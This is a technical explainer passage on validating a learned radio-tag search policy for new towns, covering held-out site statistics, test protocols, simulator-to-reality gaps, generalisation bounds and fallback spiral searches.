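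Thresholds for stopping or raising an alarm also need calibration data from conditions like those the searcher will face. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 5% needs at least 19 successful calibration searches, which take about 32 hours at 100 minutes each. If all 19 take place in one town, the guarantee covers only further searches in that town. To cover a town the team has never visited, the searches should come from at least 19 different towns typical of where the searcher will go.

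## How can a search policy be tested before it is used at a new site?

He and colleagues ran more than 20,000 test searches at five sites, enough to measure a policy's success rate at each site to within a percentage point or two. These searches are much weaker evidence of its success rate at a sixth site, because all searches at one site share the same buildings and hills.

Suppose a rescue service wants a success rate of at least 90% in any town. After training at site 1, LoRaCompass reached that target at all four held-out sites. Let q be the share of all towns where it would do so. If the four sites are a random sample of those towns, the policy passes at all four with probability q⁴. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of q at which this probability is only 5%:

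q = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

A policy that misses the target in 53% of towns would therefore still pass this test about one time in twenty. The bound rises slowly as the number of sites grows:

| Held-out sites | Lower bound if all meet the target | Lower bound if all but one do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 25% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

To support a claim of 95%, a team needs 59 sites without a failure, or 93 sites with one.

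The scores contain more information than a count of passes. LoRaCompass's four held-out scores ranged from 91.0% to 97.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If scores in different towns follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the next town has a lower bound of about 83%. But four scores are too few to show whether the distribution is normal, and the policy could score far lower in a river valley.

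More searches at the same site soon stop helping. If 188 of 200 searches succeed, the team can be 95% confident that the site's true success rate is above 90%. The next 200 searches are more useful in another town, unless the site is very close to the target.

### Which sites the sample represents

These bounds assume that the test sites are a random sample of the places where the policy will operate. He et al. took all five of their sites from one published collection of vehicle readings, and all are urban or suburban, so even 59 such sites would not support a claim about mountains. A rescue service could instead list the places where people have gone missing and draw its test sites at random from that list.

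Random sampling also fails if the results influence the test. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) recommends fixing the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions in advance. It warns against continuing until enough trials have succeeded, and against testing while conditions change, for example as the sun sets. Choosing between versions of a policy causes a similar problem. If a version meets the target in half of all towns, it has a 1/16 chance of passing at all four randomly chosen sites. If a team tries ten such versions and their results are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one passes at all four. The team should therefore choose the version at one set of sites and test it at another.

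Statisticians face the same problem with other grouped data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) considers predictions for a child from a classroom that is not in the data. It treats classrooms as interchangeable with each other, and children as interchangeable only within a classroom, which is the same structure as towns and the searches within them.

### A test protocol

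When testing the policy or choosing its settings and alarm thresholds, the team should use whole towns held out from training. Two tag positions in the same town can share terrain, building styles and radio equipment, so if one is in the training data, the other is an easier test than a new town.

At each held-out site, the team should run four conditions: the recorded signal, extra noise, changed signal statistics, and both changes together. The extra noise should include errors that persist over several readings. To change the statistics, the team can weaken all readings by a constant, make the signal fade faster with distance, or add to each cell an error that stays the same throughout the search. The combined condition matters because noise can hide the readings that would reveal an unusual site. Suppose the success rate is 94% with the recorded signal, 90% with extra noise, and 88% with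 changed statistics. If the losses added up, the combined rate would be 84%. A rate of 65% would show that the policy can handle either problem alone but not both together.

A policy's average success rate depends on the mix of starting distances in the test. He et al. drew distances evenly between 200 m and 2.5 km, so about 22% of searches began beyond 2 km, where success falls. If starting points were spread evenly over the map instead, 36% would lie beyond 2 km. Reporting success separately for each distance lets users weight the results by the distances they expect.

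The time limit needs similar treatment. At two minutes per move, 500 moves take almost 17 hours, and a child lost in winter may not survive that long. Plotting tags found against moves made would show what share of the tags the policy finds in two hours or in six.

Untrained rules should be run from the same starting points as the learned policy. Comparing their scores helps show whether a low score comes from a hard site or a bad policy, as it did with the Robbins–Monro rule for CMIYC. Other tasks need such a baseline too. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a driving test with 28 kinds of events in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%.

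*Physical AI* estimates that a team needs about 356 independent trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Searches in the same town aren't independent, so a team needs more of them. With 100 searches per town and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 99 · 0.05, or about six, to roughly 2,100 searches in 21 towns. Testing both policies in the same towns removes much of this increase, because a hard town lowers both scores. Sequential tests, which let a team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, can also reduce the number of trials. *Physical AI* reports a reduction of up to 32% for one such test, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores that record more than success or failure.

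The report should also count failures by kind:

- A searcher is lost if it runs out of moves far from the source, without circling in one area.
- It is looping if it runs out of moves while revisiting the same few cells.
- It has stopped at the wrong place if it ends the search outside the accepted distance.

Different kinds of failure have different consequences and remedies. An operator watching a map can spot a loop and intervene, while a false stop may go unnoticed until someone checks the spot. Two policies with 90% success could therefore differ greatly in usefulness if they fail in different ways.

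### What replayed readings can show

In He and colleagues' simulator, the searcher's moves determine which cell supplies the next reading, an approach called closed-loop testing. It can show, from thousands of starting points, whether a policy follows the large-scale signal pattern of a real town, escapes local peaks and stops near the tag.

Open-loop testing is weaker because it scores the moves a policy proposes along a path that someone else recorded and ignores where those moves would have led. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reviews an earlier finding that such scores failed to predict how well driving systems drove, partly because errors compound and a system's own choices lead it into unfamiliar situations. Another study found a regular relationship between open-loop scores and driving performance within one family of networks, but it did not hold across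 families. For a tag search, the share of correct moves along a bus route would have the same weakness, since a single bad cell can trap a searcher.

Even closed-loop replay has gaps where nobody took readings. The vehicles that collect readings keep to roads, but a searcher may enter a park or a wood. The simulator must then estimate the signal or forbid the move, and either choice affects the result. An empty cell may mean that the signal was too weak to detect or that no vehicle passed. The team should report how often searches enter empty cells. If successful searches often do, the score depends partly on how the simulator fills the gaps.

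*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) partly solves the problem for cameras by generating synthetic views around the recorded path before the test begins. Its scores correlated strongly with closed-loop results across 83 driving planners. A radio version would need a signal model that works between the roads.

Replay can also lose correlations in time. The tag simulator's histograms don't record the order of the readings, so a long run of weak readings is replayed as occasional weak ones. A simple stress test is to draw one reading per cell at the start of a search and return the same value at every visit, so that averaging repeated readings doesn't reduce the error. If success barely changes, the policy probably doesn't rely on errors being independent.

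A replay on an open grid also doesn't test the detours a searcher may have to make. In the field trial on foot, streets and buildings sometimes blocked the recommended direction, and the searcher took the best available alternative. A map of walkable streets could add these detours to the replay.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

The closest recent evidence comes from a warehouse robot. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) tested three navigation policies in a real building and in its digital twin, a detailed simulated copy. Each policy combined a network trained by imitation with corrections from reinforcement learning. In the hardest fixed layout, where robots and carts blocked the direct route, each policy made about 30 attempts in the real building.

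| Training data | Success in the simulated copy | Success in the real building |
|---|---|---|
| Other simulated buildings | 51% | 7% |
| The simulated copy of this building | 72% | 55% |
| The same, with photorealistic versions of the images added | 71% | 83% |

The last two policies looked equal in simulation but differed by 28 points in real trials. Abi Hana and colleagues caution that the simulated trials varied more widely than the real ones, so simulated and real scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a team choosing by simulated score would have had no reason to prefer the better policy. The company's hand-built system reached the goal in every real trial, but it had a map and laser scanners, while the learned policies had one camera.

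In further comparisons on robot arms, simulation usually ranked policies correctly but gave inaccurate success rates. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) ran five systems on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on a real arm. The two rankings were identical, but simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too high. One policy succeeded in 56% of simulated trials and 24% of real ones. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by an average of 31 points. In *DREAM* (2026), simulation ranked three policies correctly, but its scores were mostly 7 to 14 points too low.

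Many studies summarise the agreement between simulated and real results with a correlation coefficient, which doesn't detect a constant error. For example, simulated scores of 60%, 70% and 80% correlate perfectly with real scores of 20%, 30% and 40%. The correlation also depends on which tasks are included. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials, but its results for opening and closing things are less certain. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 for all tasks. In one of those tasks, the policy did well in both simulation and reality but in different ways, so similar success rates don't guarantee similar behaviour.

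A simulator that predicts well in one setup may not do so in another. Hickok describes a later re-test of SIMPLER, a simulator for robot arms, in which its ranking of policies agreed only weakly with 1,115 new real trials. Tuning can improve a simulator's predictions. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), adjusting the simulator's settings raised the correlation between simulated and real performance from 0.18 to 0.844 for a navigating robot. But a simulator tuned at one site needs to be checked again at others.

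None of these robots was searching for a hidden source. The light-seeking drone's task was closer to that, and it did almost as well in flight as in simulation, but its simulator used the lamp's brightness curve from the test room. For an unsurveyed town, simulation is useful for rejecting bad policies and choosing between clearly different ones. The simulated success rate is a poor predictor of success in the town, and a lead of a few points is not enough to choose one policy over another.

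### Certifying a policy from few trials

A few real trials can correct a large set of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each real trial with a simulation of the same situation and estimate the real success rate as

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

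Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated searches. In another 20 searches, each run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds in 85% of the simulated runs and 70% of the real ones. The correction is −15 points, so the estimated real success rate is 90% − 15 points = 75%. The method also gives a valid confidence interval if the pairs are a random sample of the situations of interest.

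Badithela and colleagues tested this method with a robot arm and 60 paired trials. It saved about 25% of real trials when the correlation between paired real and simulated scores was 0.72, about 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was near zero. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, their difference has a lower variance than the real score only when their correlation exceeds 0.5. For a new search site, each pair would need a real search for a tag hidden at a known position, preferably in a different town each time.

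Exact binomial bounds, like the one for four towns, are the simplest tool when there is no simulator. Vincent and colleagues use a tighter version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. For four passes out of four, this raises the average bound from 47% to 61%, but a single bound can fall anywhere from 47% to 100% depending on the random number. Two teams with identical results could report very different bounds, so the plain version is easier to defend when lives depend on the decision.

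Both tools need trials that played no part in training. Generalisation bounds can instead use the training environments themselves. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, train a probability distribution P over policies and draw a policy from it for use. They choose a starting distribution P₀ before seeing the data. With N random training environments, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

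KL(training failure rate ‖ true failure rate) ≤ [KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / N

The guarantee is weaker if the policy moves far from P₀ to fit the training environments, but training in more environments strengthens it. For a simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles, the guarantee based on 100 training environments was an average success rate of at least 82.2%, with 99% confidence. The true rate, measured in 100,000 new environments, was about 91.3%. With 10,000 training environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4%.

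This guarantee applies to average performance across environments, so it doesn't limit how badly the policy does in any one of them. A high guaranteed success rate also requires many training sites. With 20 training towns and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees at most about 77% success, even for a policy that never failed in training.

Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone using a policy with a guaranteed success rate of at least 88.6%, calculated from 1,000 simulated environments. It succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights, which agrees with the guarantee, but those flights by themselves support a lower bound of only 72% on the success rate. They also didn't test sensor shift, because the drone had no obstacle sensor. Instead, a computer used the tracked positions of the drone and obstacles to calculate what a sensor would have measured.

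An extended version of the guarantee covers environments from a different distribution, if its KL divergence from the training distribution stays below a chosen limit. With 5,000 environments and a limit of 0.082, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the true rate in one shifted distribution within that limit was about 91.8%. Nobody knows the right limit for unsurveyed towns, and the same is true of the radius used in worst-case training.

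### Handing over to a fixed pattern

No practical test can rule out a site where the policy will fail, so a searcher also needs a way to recover. It could switch to a fixed pattern, such as a spiral, when its uncertainty estimate is high, when it repeatedly visits the same cells, or when it reaches a limit on the number of moves. A team could set that limit so that 95% of successful test searches finish within it.

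The time a spiral search takes depends mostly on how close the policy has brought the searcher to the tag. Covering every cell up to 500 m away in each direction takes 120 moves, or four hours at two minutes per move. If the searcher only needs to pass within 100 m of the tag, spacing the tracks 200 m apart roughly halves that time. Most of LoRaCompass's failures ended within 500 m of the tag, so a local spiral could find the tag in many of those cases. But if the searcher has drifted 2 km away, the spiral takes over 50 hours.

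False alarms add fewer moves. If the trigger interrupts 5% of the searches that would have succeeded, and each interruption adds 120 moves, those searches take 6 more moves on average.

A limit on moves doesn't catch a false stop, because the search ends before reaching the limit. If the target is a missing person, rescuers will see that nobody is there and can start the spiral at once. If it is an invisible gas leak, they need a separate measurement to confirm the location.

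These figures are calculated, and the direct measurements come from other kinds of robots. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking robot to a balancing policy when it predicts a fall or is too uncertain. Switching reduced failures at every level of disturbance, especially when the walking policy had noisy sensors, and the monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking. Under the hardest pushes, confident warnings came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot hit the ground. A tag searcher has minutes to react, but no clear event like a fall shows that its search is failing.

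*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a check for several unfamiliar observations in a row with a measure of uncertainty about the next action, and calibrates both on a few successful runs. This kind of monitor may raise false alarms in a new town, where nearly every reading could look unfamiliar even when the search is going well. The team should therefore test the policy, the trigger and the fixed pattern together at the held-out sites, and include the moves after a handover in the search time.
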